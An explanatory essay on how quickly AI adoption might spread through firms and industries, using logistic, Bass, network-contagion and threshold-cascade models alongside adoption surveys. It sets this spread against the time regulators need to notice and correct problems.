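# How fast AI could spread across industries, and how much time that leaves for oversight

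## Adoption, cascades and the time available for oversight

Diffusion, the spread of a new technology from its first users to the rest of an economy, tends to be slow. Electric motors and computers each took decades to reach most American businesses. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to spread too, and its speed affects how much time people have to test and regulate it. If AI moves gradually from one industry to the next, authorities can learn what goes wrong for early users and correct it before most firms rely on the same systems. If it instead spreads in a cascade, in which adoption by some firms and industries sets off adoption by many others, much of the economy could depend on AI before anyone has tested it there.

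Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out the arguments for both rapid and slow diffusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Those who expect rapid diffusion point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, and argue that far more capable systems could solve their own deployment problems. Those who expect slow diffusion reply that sign-ups are the wrong measure, because economies change through deep integration of the technology into production. They argue that regulatory approval, liability and reorganisation delay this integration however capable the technology is. Sarma and colleagues conclude that present data on adoption and productivity are consistent with either view.

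The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control while too little is known about its effects to justify controlling it. In a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Part of the reason is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, identifies the obstacle to late control as the groups that have grown up around a technology and have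 an interest in its continuing. How long governments have between acting too early and acting too late depends on how fast AI spreads, and measuring that speed requires defining what is spreading.

### What counts as adoption

Economists class electricity and information technology, and often steam, as general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave the term its usual meaning: a technology that many sectors use as an input, that has room to keep improving, and that makes research and development in those sectors more productive. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) notes that most technologies have each of these features to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree rather than in kind.

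Each feature makes oversight harder. A technology that spreads across many sectors falls under many regulators, most of whom know their industry better than they know the technology. Because the technology keeps improving, firms may no longer be running the version an evaluator tested last year. And if it makes further inventions easier, some of its eventual uses do not yet exist when regulators write the first rules.

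Adoption here means a firm's or a person's first regular use of the technology. Published figures depend heavily on what each survey counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025, in which adoption ranges from 18% (the share of firms using AI) to 78% (the share of the labour force working at a firm that does). The figures also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; it then began to ask about use in any business function. Reported adoption in manufacturing more than doubled between the old series and the new one.

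Even a well-phrased question about adoption does not measure depth of use, meaning how much of an adopter's work the technology does or how far the adopter has reorganised around it. An insurer might have 200 employees who each work 40 hours a week, six of whom, all in marketing, use a chatbot to draft emails for about an hour a week each. The manager could truthfully say that the business uses AI in at least one of its functions, so the insurer would count as an adopter. But the chatbot would play a part in only about 6 of the firm's 8,000 weekly working hours, or less than 0.1 per cent.

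Three years later the same insurer sends every claim through an AI model, which reads the documents, estimates the damage and proposes a payment. Clerks check only the largest claims. The firm has let half of its clerks go and shut down its old claims software. The manager gives the same answer as before, so the adoption statistic does not change. But if someone now discovers that the model undervalues a certain kind of claim, the insurer cannot just switch it off. It would have to hire and train clerks and rebuild the old process while unpaid claims piled up.

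Something similar happened with electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau recount that around 1900, many textile firms replaced steam power with an electric motor but kept the layout of their mills, using the motor to turn the existing shafts that drove the looms.

Much current AI adoption is also shallow. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) distinguishes between AI use by firms, in business functions and in workers' tasks. Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Some workers use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it in their tasks. A briefing by the think tank Brookings (2026) calls the number of adopters the extensive margin and the depth of change in their work the intensive margin. It cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in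 which about 70% of firms actively used AI, but about 90% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Organisations that already use AI can also start using it much more heavily while the number of adopters stays the same. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations. Between June 2025 and March 2026, its total output of text, measured in tokens (short pieces of words), grew about sevenfold. Among organisations that already had it in June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold. Because both figures start from the same June 2025 output, these existing customers account for roughly half of the total growth, which a regulator who counted only new adopters would have missed. The data cover only one company's customers, and the amount of text a model produces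 is only a rough guide to how much a firm depends on it.

### The S-curve and takeoff time

A graph of the share of adopters over time often looks like a stretched letter S: nearly flat at first, steep in the middle, flat again near the top. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, t0 is the time when the share reaches 50%, and r sets the speed. Equivalently, the share grows at the rate r × s × (1 − s). Growth is slow when there are few adopters or few non-adopters left, and fastest at the midpoint, where the share rises by r/4 a year. That is 12.5 percentage points a year if r = 0.5 and under 4 if r = 0.15.

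A convenient measure of speed is the takeoff time, the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 50%. It follows from the formula in a few steps. For s to equal 0.1, the denominator must equal 10, so e^(−r(t − t0)) must equal 9. Taking logarithms gives −r(t − t0) = ln 9, and therefore t = t0 − (ln 9)/r. The share reaches 50% at t0. The difference between the two dates is

takeoff time = (ln 9)/r ≈ 2.2/r

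If r is 0.15 a year, takeoff lasts about 15 years. If r is 0.5, it lasts about 4.4 years.

By the same reasoning, going from 1% to 10% before takeoff takes (ln 11)/r, or about 2.4/r. That is 16 years in the slow case and 4.8 in the fast one, slightly longer than the takeoff itself. While the share is low, its growth rate is a better guide to the speed of adoption than its level, since a small share on a logistic curve doubles about every 4.6 years when r is 0.15 and about every 1.4 years when r is 0.5. An observer with a few years of consistent data could tell these apart long before either reached 10%, provided that the curve was logistic and r stayed constant.

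The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts, which is often untrue. If adoption levels off at 80% of the population, the constant rises from 2.2 to about 2.5, and if it levels off at 60%, the constant rises to 3.2. With r = 0.5, takeoff then takes 4.9 or 6.4 years, respectively, instead of 4.4. If adoption levels off below 50%, it never reaches the level that marks the end of takeoff.

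### Why a steep curve need not be a cascade

*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) shows that a steep S-curve does not prove adoption was contagious, because a process without contagion can also produce an S-curve. The logistic curve describes pure contagion, in which people adopt after hearing about an innovation from someone who already has it (the Bass model adds people who hear of it from outside sources). Young's example of a process without contagion is a product whose price falls over time. Firms differ in what adoption costs them, so those with the lowest costs adopt first, then those with the next lowest, and so on. No firm needs to learn from, imitate or compete with another.

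The two processes can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose each firm has a highest monthly price it will pay for an AI service, and these limits cluster around a middle value in a logistic distribution with a scale of $20. If the price falls by $10 every year, the share of adopters follows the logistic formula with r = 10/20 = 0.5. Takeoff lasts 4.4 years, as it would under contagion with the same r.

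Removing some adopters would show whether adoption spreads from firm to firm or only follows a falling price. Suppose a government bans the service in one industry. If a falling price alone drives adoption, firms in every other industry still adopt on the same dates. If adopters influence non-adopters, the ban also slows adoption elsewhere, because the banned firms no longer pass on their experience, put pressure on rivals or ask their suppliers to use compatible systems. A cascade requires this feedback from adopters to non-adopters, and it also requires speed. Contagion with r = 0.15 has this feedback but needs 15 years to take off, so it is better described as slow accumulation. The exact conditions for a cascade depend on how many other adopters each firm wants to see before it adopts.

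Where feedback is strong, overseers can slow everyone's adoption by limiting a few early users, and letting those users go ahead can commit many others to adopting. Where price drives adoption, early users provide useful evidence, but restraining them does not delay adoption elsewhere. Young points out that some outside cause could explain almost any rising adoption curve, so the curve alone cannot show which mechanism is at work. But different mechanisms tend to produce different patterns of early acceleration, so good early data can help distinguish them. Records of which firms adopted, when, and after contact with whom are even more useful.

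### The oversight window and response time

This section uses two terms to compare how fast AI spreads with how fast government acts. The oversight window is the time between when a deployment becomes visible to overseers and when it is so widespread that it is much harder to correct. The response time is the time overseers need to notice a problem, evaluate it, decide what to do and put the decision into force.

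Both owe something to Collingridge. He used "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision and "entrenchment" for a technology's having become hard to change. Genus and Stirling explain that he found response times and control costs were worst for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power. A chatbot subscription in a marketing department has few of these features from the customer's side, but a claims department rebuilt around a model has at least some, so the time left for oversight depends partly on how deeply organisations use AI.

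Nobody can directly observe when the window ends, so takeoff time is a proxy for its length. By this measure, the window is long enough if response time is shorter than takeoff time.

In a hypothetical example, the authorities need six months to notice a fault, nine months to evaluate it, a year to agree on a rule and another year to bring it into force, for a total response time of three and a quarter years. With r = 0.15, the rule takes effect more than eleven years before half the population has adopted, and with r = 0.5, a little over one year before. If r is above about 0.68, the rule takes effect after half the population has adopted.

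The result depends on when authorities first notice the technology, so better early measurement can help as much as faster legislation. If they notice it only at 20% adoption, because official surveys are infrequent or use the wrong question, the time left until 50% shrinks to (ln 4)/r. With r = 0.5 that is 2.8 years, and the same authorities, working at the same pace, finish about half a year late, when about 56% have adopted.

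Passing the test doesn't guarantee good oversight, because a rule can arrive in time and still be a bad one. The test also depends on authorities observing before they act. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this order would hold if AI able to do most economically valuable work arrived in the late 2020s, because the most important decisions might then have to be made before the evidence was available.

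The 50% mark is a weak point because it counts all firms equally, whatever their size. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms and provide 56.2% of employment. If all of them adopted a system and no smaller firm did, adoption would be below 1% of firms and takeoff would not have begun, even though most employees would work for an adopter. That case is extreme, but the largest firms do have the highest adoption rates. Weighting firms by employment corrects for size, but it counts a firm's whole workforce even when only one department uses AI.

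A few deployments can also cause serious harm if they are in a payment network or a hospital system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, after release. That form of correction is therefore lost even before the first firm adopts such a model.

Adoption can also reach 50% well before the window for oversight closes. If half of all firms use AI the way the insurer's marketing department did in its first year, regulators could still order changes at little cost. The window would close as firms dismantled their old ways of working, which a count of adopters does not measure.

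## Contagion models: adoption passed from firm to firm

The simplest models of a cascade treat a new technology like an infectious disease, which non-adopters catch from the adopters they meet. Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, and each adopter talks to ten other firms a year, chosen at random. Ten adopters have 100 conversations a year, nearly all of them with non-adopters. With 500 adopters there are 5,000 conversations, about 2,500 of them with non-adopters. With 950 there are 9,500, but fewer than 500 are with non-adopters. If a fixed fraction of the conversations with non-adopters leads to adoption, adoption grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, following a logistic curve.

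### Corn, locomotives and profit

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed. He described each area by when the spread began, how fast it went and the level at which it stopped. Parts of Iowa reached 10% by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not get there until after 1948. Iowa's farmers also moved faster once they had started. His *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) gives the speed on a scale where 1 means the share rose from 12% to 88% in four years and 0.5 means it took eight. The scale closely matches r in the logistic formula, so these speeds correspond to takeoff times of about 2.2 and 4.4 years.

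Griliches explained Alabama's lag in adopting hybrid corn mostly by profit, whereas a pure contagion model would explain it by farmers' lack of contact with early adopters. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and served the richest markets first, so good hybrids began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s. Once seed was on sale, farmers on productive land switched faster. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20% almost everywhere, so these farmers gained more bushels per acre and needed fewer harvests to notice the difference. Griliches accepted that knowledge takes time to spread, but he could not explain the differences between states with social variables such as living standards.

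*Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (Metcalfe, 2005) describes a 1961 study of 12 innovations in four industries, in which the American economist Edwin Mansfield combined contagion and profit in one equation. Mansfield assumed that the fraction of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on the share of firms that have already adopted it, how profitable it is and how much it costs to install. On average, it took five to ten years for half of the major firms in an industry to begin using an innovation. Profitability and cost accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in speed. Twelve innovations are a small sample for such a precise result, but it suggests that adopters influence holdouts faster when the technology is more profitable.

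Both men also found that adopters began cautiously. Almost no farmer planted hybrids on all of his corn land the first time he tried them. More than 70% of the 30 railroads that Mansfield chose at random took over eight years to switch fully to diesel locomotives.

### The Bass equation

Pure contagion cannot explain how the first firm adopts, since it has nobody to catch the technology from. In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied the sales of new consumer goods, proposed an equation that allows for this:

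dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, so 1 − F is the share who have not. The number p is the yearly rate at which the rest adopt because of outside influence. The number q measures imitation, which has a greater effect as F grows. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) gives advertising as an example of outside influence and word of mouth as an example of imitation. For AI in firms, p would also cover adoption that happens when a software company adds AI features to a product its customers already use.

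If the outside-influence rate p is 0.03 a year and the imitation rate q is 0.38, adoption at launch grows by 3 percentage points a year, all of it from outside influence. Imitation becomes the stronger force once adoption (F) passes 8%, because qF then exceeds p. This happens a little under two years after launch. Over the whole process, imitation accounts for almost four fifths of all adoptions.

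To find when adoption is growing fastest, multiply out the right-hand side, which gives p + (q − p)F − qF². This is largest when q − p − 2qF = 0, or F = (q − p)/2q, which here is 46%. Solving the equation for the time at which F reaches that level gives

peak time = ln(q/p)/(p + q) = ln(12.7)/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

At the peak, adoption rises by about 11 percentage points a year. The table shows what happens when either parameter doubles, and when there is no imitation.

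| p | q | Years to reach 10% | Years to peak | Takeoff time (10% to 50%), years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.06 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 19.6 |

Doubling p and doubling q each bring the peak forward by about two years, but doubling q leaves less time for oversight. More outside influence (p) mainly makes adoption start sooner, while more imitation (q) shortens the rise itself. The hypothetical authorities in the previous section, who needed three and a quarter years to respond to a fault, would finish before takeoff ends in the first two cases and after it ends in the third.

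They would also find it hard to tell early on which case they were in. One year after launch, adoption is 3.6% with the original parameters and 4.4% with q doubled, and results from AI surveys differ by far more than this gap.

The values of p and q can also change over time. Metcalfe points out that suppliers and users usually keep improving an innovation as it spreads, which makes it more profitable for those who have not yet adopted it. Limited supply can hold adoption back, and the older technology may improve too. An estimate of q from the first few years of AI adoption would therefore reflect the products of those years, and better models could raise q.

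### What passes between firms

A firm has to hear of a technology, come to believe that it pays and work out how to use it, whereas a person can catch a disease passively from a single contact. *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies* (Dahlke, Beck and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two ways in which other firms can help with this. Under mimetic pressure, a firm copies what it sees around it, for example at industry events or through employees who change jobs. In direct transmission, firms pass on knowledge through joint research or regular business. Observation mostly conveys knowledge already put into words, while working together can also convey unwritten practical know-how.

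The insurer in the previous section uses an AI model to read every claim. If it advertises that it now pays within two days, its rivals learn that such a system can work, but not how to build one. A rival that hires the manager who ran the project also learns which claims the model got wrong and how the clerks' jobs had to change. A consultant could take the same lessons to a bank. The supplier that built the system can sell it to every other insurer, and any fault in the model will spread with it.

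Copying takes work even with a good example to follow. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports a study of 48 new products in which imitation took, on average, about 70% of the time and 65% of the money spent on the original. These figures are for firms that copy a rival's product. A firm that buys a finished AI system avoids much of that effort but still has to reorganise its own work. In a theoretical model by Jovanovic and MacDonald, the gap between leading and lagging firms prompts the laggards to make the effort to imitate. If that is right, q depends partly on how large an advantage the early adopters gain.

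### Why clustered contacts slow the spread between industries

The Bass equation assumes that every firm is equally likely to meet every other. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) calls this homogeneous mixing and describes it as the most basic approach, used when detailed data on contacts are missing. In practice, insurers deal mostly with other insurers, and hospitals with other hospitals.

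Suppose that every bank already uses a technology and no insurer does. Insurers ignore advertising and imitate their contacts at the rate q = 0.38, but only one in twenty of those contacts is a bank, and the rest are other insurers. The banks are then a constant outside influence on the insurers, so the Bass equation applies with p = 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.019 and q = 0.38 × 0.95 = 0.361. Adoption among insurers reaches 10% after about 3 years and 50% after 8. If half of their contacts were banks, adoption would reach 50% in less than three years. If only one in a hundred were banks, it would reach 10% after 6.6 years and 50% after 12.1.

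Reducing the banks' share of contacts from one in twenty to one in a hundred more than doubles the wait until 10% adoption, but lengthens takeoff only from 4.9 to 5.6 years. The regulator of a late industry therefore gets more time to learn from the early ones, but only slightly more time once adoption in its own industry is under way.

Clustering also makes many of a firm's contacts redundant, because partners that deal with one another have often already heard the news from someone else. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that in models where people can catch a disease only once, clustering makes outbreaks smaller and raises the transmission rate the disease needs to spread widely. Where people can catch it again after recovering, one line of analysis suggests that clustering lowers that rate. One plausible reason is that members of a close group can keep reinfecting each other. Technology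 adoption resembles the second case if firms give up a technology and later return to it.

### AI adoption in Germany, Austria and Switzerland

Dahlke and colleagues tested the epidemic view on AI. In early 2022 they collected the text of 1,140,494 company websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and used a keyword search to find 247,846 paragraphs that mentioned AI. They labelled 3,000 paragraphs by hand and used them to train a language model to separate superficial mentions, such as news items, from "deep" knowledge, such as a description of AI in the company's own products, processes or staff. They counted a company as an adopter if its website had at least one deep paragraph. The method correctly classified about 92% of a random sample of 204 companies.

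By this measure, 1.5% of companies had adopted AI. Surveys from the same period found adoption of around 10% in several European countries, but they also counted firms that used AI only slightly. The website measure comes closer to measuring depth of use because it identifies firms that present AI as part of their business. It misses firms that use AI without advertising it, for instance to sort job applications, and it works best on firms that develop AI themselves.

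The researchers used hyperlinks between company websites to trace contacts in a network of 380,805 firms. They then estimated how the chance that a firm had adopted AI varied with its surroundings, its links and its position in the network, controlling for its size, age, location and apparent innovativeness.

When the share of adopters among the other firms in a company's sector was 10 percentage points higher, the company's own chance of adopting was about 2 points higher, a large difference when the average is 1.5%. The figure for its region was similar. The sector's influence was weaker for firms that already had many links to adopters, perhaps because firms with good direct sources have less need to copy others.

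Firms were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to be adopters if their share of links to companies with deep AI knowledge was 10 points higher. The difference was about 2 points when those links ran in both directions, which suggests a closer relationship. Two-way links to companies with only superficial knowledge had no significant association with adoption. Links to adopters were more strongly associated with adoption when the two companies described similar businesses on their websites, but physical distance did not seem to weaken the association.

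Adoption was most strongly associated with the number of connections a firm had within the network of companies with AI knowledge and their direct contacts. In the wider business network, adopters were mostly on the edge. They had many links to one another but held few of the central positions from which knowledge could reach distant parts of the economy. Adoption was concentrated in a few regions, often near AI research centres, and in sectors such as information technology, electronics, consulting and finance. Dahlke and colleagues describe a "rather closed system of AI adopters" and suggest that this may be why AI was spreading so slowly.

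Contagion within clusters would produce this pattern, but so could other processes. The data come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether firms adopted AI after linking to adopters or linked to adopters because they already used AI. Firms with similar interests may seek each other out. The researchers say their results are correlations and should not be read as causal. They found the same main associations in a survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms from 2019 and 2020, which makes it less likely that the website method created them.

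The websites also predate most use of generative AI, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Before then, a firm that wanted AI usually needed specialists, who were concentrated in a few places. Dahlke and colleagues note that large language models reduce the need for specialists and could break up the clusters they found. In the Bass equation, a chatbot that any firm can buy online raises p everywhere at once, even in industries that have no contact with early adopters. Know-how from other firms may still matter for deeper uses, such as the insurer's claims system, so the older pattern could persist there.

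### When adoption goes into reverse

In the models so far, adopters never stop using the technology. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* argues that users need continuing reinforcement to keep using it. Without that reinforcement, the number of users can fall.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, published in February, present a network model with this property. (An AI winter is a period in which interest in AI and funding for it collapse, as in the 1980s.) The units in their network are technologies rather than firms, and demand for each can fall as well as rise. Each technology has a supply x, a demand y, an investment z and a market capacity u, the level towards which demand grows. With b, c, k and r as constants, the first three change as follows:

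dx/dt = bz − kx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

Investment increases supply, which uses up demand by meeting it. Each sale attracts more investment, at a rate set by α. If α is low, the market settles down. If α is above a critical value, investment overshoots. Supply grows until it has exhausted demand, then investors withdraw and supply shrinks. Demand then recovers and starts the next boom.

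The network adds a second source of instability. A technology's market capacity u grows when demand for related technologies exceeds demand for it, and the diffusion rate σ sets the speed of that growth. Roman and Bertolotti ran this model with ten technologies, each with five neighbours on average. With α at 0.001, a level at which a single market does not cycle, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.005 turned a steady market into one with irregular booms and busts. Each boom tended to be larger than the last, and demand eventually collapsed to zero. The cycles began at lower rates of investment or diffusion in networks where a few technologies had most of the connections, because these hubs made the others rise and fall together.

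The model therefore shows one way fast diffusion could undo itself, but not that this will happen to AI. Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and did not fit them to data. Their main comparison with a real boom is to trading in non-fungible tokens, a type of digital collectible, which the simulated cycles resemble. They call a new AI winter plausible but not inevitable, and their model gives no date for one. It treats all technologies as identical and leaves out shocks from outside the market, such as a recession or a new law. It also assumes that meeting demand reduces it, whereas a firm that finds AI useful for one task may want it for more.

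The model doesn't represent individual firms, so it leaves out how hard it is for a firm to stop using AI. Cancelling a chatbot subscription is much easier than replacing an insurer's claims system. A bust would probably remove the firms that use AI least deeply first, leaving those whose systems are hardest to correct.

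## Threshold models: when adoption stalls and when it cascades

In a contagion model, one contact with an adopter can be enough to convert a firm, so adoption keeps spreading as long as firms keep meeting. Many firms are more cautious. A hospital's managers may wait until half of the hospitals they know have used a system without trouble, however often they talk to one enthusiastic early user. If enough firms behave like this, a technology can stall at a few per cent of the market, or it can pass a critical point and spread quickly through the rest.

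### A gap of one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs at least two others to join first, so nobody follows.

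The two crowds are almost identical, which is why Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. Firms in an industry where 1% use AI may be nearly as willing to use it as firms in an industry where all of them do.

He applied the same reasoning to strikes, voting and the diffusion of innovations. A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for them, so waiting for others can be rational. An insurer might wait because trained staff will be easier to hire once its rivals use the system, or because its managers would take less blame for a failure that many firms shared.

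To find where adoption ends up, let F(x) be the share of firms whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share that has adopted by round t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Adoption stops when F(r) = r, because by then every firm whose threshold has been met has adopted. The rule also determines how fast adoption spreads. In Granovetter's first crowd, everyone eventually joins, but only one person does so in each round, so participation takes 40 rounds to rise from 10% to 50%.

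Granovetter also tried a bell curve (a normal distribution) of thresholds with a mean of 25%. As he widened the spread around that mean, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2 percentage points.

Below that point, with a standard deviation of 12, his rule gives adoption of 2%, 3%, 3% and 3% in successive rounds before it stalls at 4%. Above it, with a standard deviation of 13, adoption goes 3%, 4%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 16%, 23%, 45%, 94%, 100%. Growth in the second case slows over the first few rounds, so anyone extrapolating from them would predict a stall there too. If each round lasts three months, adoption passes 10% in the seventh round and reaches 94% a year later. The last firm adopts within three years, before the hypothetical authorities in the first section, who needed three and a quarter years, could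 respond.

Chance also matters. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly, as in the first example. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these crowds would have nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% would have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. More than half would end with one rioter or none. By the same logic, two countries with equally willing firms could end up with very different levels of adoption.

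*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) examines groups that start with a single instigator and finds that the outcome depends heavily on how common very low thresholds are. In one version, the share of the group with a threshold of x or lower is x^α. Suppose 1% have adopted. If α is 0.8, about 2.5% are willing to adopt, so adoption grows, and in a large group it continues to 100%. If α is 1.2, only 0.4% are willing, so adoption stalls. In an infinitely large group, the final share of adopters jumps from 0% to 100% as α falls below 1. But if the group also contains many people with very high thresholds, the final share rises smoothly from zero instead of jumping.

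### Too few contacts and too many

In Granovetter's basic model, people give everyone in the crowd equal weight, but he noted that they often give more weight to those they know. Someone with a threshold of 50% would stay out of a riot that 48 of 100 people had joined. But if that person had 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and counted each friend twice, the weighted share would be 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person would join.

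In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) assumed that each member of a network sees only its own contacts and adopts once a threshold fraction of them have. Watts called a member vulnerable if one adopter among its k contacts is enough to convert it, which requires a threshold of at most 1/k. A firm with an 18% threshold is vulnerable if it has five contacts, because one adopter is 20% of them. If it has six contacts, one adopter is only 17% of them, so the firm does not adopt.

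A single adopter can start a large cascade only if vulnerable firms form a connected cluster that spans the network. If they form separate groups instead, adoption spreads through one group and stops. Once a spanning cluster has adopted, firms that were not vulnerable begin to have several adopters among their connections. In Watts's simulations, nearly every firm with a path to the cluster then adopted too.

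Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, write the condition for such a cluster as κ > 1, where

κ = (1/z) × Σ k(k − 1) p(k) F(1/k)

Here z is the average number of contacts, p(k) is the share of firms with k contacts, and the sum runs over k from 2 upwards. A link from an adopter leads to a firm with k contacts with probability k × p(k)/z, because firms with more links are easier to reach. That firm is vulnerable with probability F(1/k), and if it adopts, it can influence k − 1 others. So κ is the average number of new links from adopters that each such link creates, and adoption dies out if κ is below 1.

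In a network with random links where every firm's threshold is 18%, κ is 0.98 when firms have one contact on average, 1.94 when they have three and 0.34 when they have eight. It is lower at one contact because adoption has few links to spread along, and at eight because a single adopter is usually too small a share of a firm's contacts to meet the threshold.

Cascades near the upper limit are rare but very large. In one set of 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 members, Watts found only one cascade, which spread through the whole network. The other 999 trials died out quickly, and nothing distinguished the successful one beforehand. An industry in this position could ignore hundreds of AI products and then adopt the next one almost completely, so its failure to adopt earlier products would be poor evidence about the future.

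Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal found that more contacts can also help a cascade. If very low thresholds are common enough, each additional contact creates more opportunities to spread the technology than it removes, so dense networks favour cascades. They found the boundary at α = 1, the same value as Fontanari. However, they leave clustering out of their networks and assume that a firm's threshold is unrelated to its number of contacts. Large companies probably violate the second assumption, because they have many contacts and tend to adopt AI early.

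These results concern cascades that begin with one firm or very few. Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, simulated larger starts on a network of 4,500 members with an average of 11.5 contacts each and thresholds between a fifth and a quarter. A single adopter had no realistic chance of starting a cascade. About 215 random adopters, just under 5% of the network, converted almost everyone in roughly one attempt in five. The success rate rose from zero with somewhat fewer initial adopters to 100% with somewhat more. Some successful cascades shrank almost to nothing before growing rapidly, which Whitney calls "near death" behaviour. A software supplier that switched on an AI feature for 5% of an industry overnight might therefore start a cascade that would not happen if the same customers adopted separately and saw no one follow.

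### Copying success and copying the crowd

In the models discussed so far, firms count adopters without considering whether those adopters benefited. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates 1,000 firms over 100 periods to see whether this matters. Each firm observes four others on average. Firms that have adopted a digital technology grow by an average of 150% per period, with wide variation, and those that haven't grow by 15%.

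The study compared three adoption rules. Under the first, each non-adopter has a fixed chance of adopting in every period, whatever other firms do. Under the second, a firm adopts when the share of adopters among all its contacts reaches its threshold. The third works the same way, except that firms copy only successful peers, so the share counts only contacts with higher valuations than the firm's. Thresholds averaged 70%, but a tenth of firms had much lower ones. At the start, 1% of firms had the technology.

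A run counted as a cascade only if at least half of the firms adopted, adoption rose from 10% to 50% within 45 periods, and it rose by at least 2 percentage points in at least one period. This definition excludes slow growth in adoption, no matter how many firms eventually adopt.

| Rule | Median final adoption | Runs that cascaded | Median takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance | 50% | 0% | 83 periods |
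| Copy the crowd | 1.2% | 0% | no takeoff |
| Copy successful peers | 90% | 99% | 19 periods |

Arithmetic explains part of the gap between the last two rows. If a firm with four contacts and a threshold of 70% copies the crowd, it adopts only when at least three of those contacts have. When only 1% of firms have the technology, almost no firm has even two adopters among its contacts. If the firm copies successful peers, it counts only the contacts doing better than itself. One adopter can then be enough, because it may be the only contact that counts, which puts adoption at 100%. When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful adopters, none of 250 runs cascaded.

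They then gave firms more contacts, which they consider more realistic. Firms with 20 contacts typically adopted after seeing about 9 successful adopters, and firms with 50 contacts after seeing about 25. With 50 contacts, even the rule that required two successful adopters led to cascades in up to 68% of runs, if at least 0.5% of firms started with the technology. The original rule no longer produced cascades when firms had 100 or more contacts.

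The simulation therefore shows that copying the crowd fails to spread adoption when thresholds are high and early adopters are few. Copying the crowd can still produce a cascade in other conditions. In Granovetter's riot example, each person responded only to how many others had joined, and all 100 eventually did.

Firms also need to see their peers' success before they can copy it. In runs with less variation in adopters' returns, cascades never occurred when adopters grew 1.5 times as fast as other firms. They occurred in 8% of runs when adopters grew twice as fast, 60% at three times and 89% at five times. Most firms that use AI seem to be far from having such an advantage. In the executive survey from the first section, about 90% reported no effect on employment or productivity. If some firms did begin to pull visibly ahead of their rivals, adoption could speed up even if the number of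 adopters had barely changed beforehand.

Almirall and colleagues also found, as Granovetter had, that the average threshold alone is a poor predictor of whether adoption will cascade. On a network close to the tipping point, adoption cascaded in 20% of runs when all firms had the same threshold. It cascaded in 96% when a tenth of firms had low thresholds and the rest had slightly higher ones, with the average unchanged. In most of their comparisons, however, a similar-sized reduction in every firm's threshold worked at least as well as having a receptive minority.

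Cascades also depended on where the first adopters were placed. Adoption cascaded in 47% of runs when they were placed at random, 86% when they were the best-connected firms, and only 16% when they were grouped in one cluster. A regulator who knew only how many firms had adopted would miss this difference.

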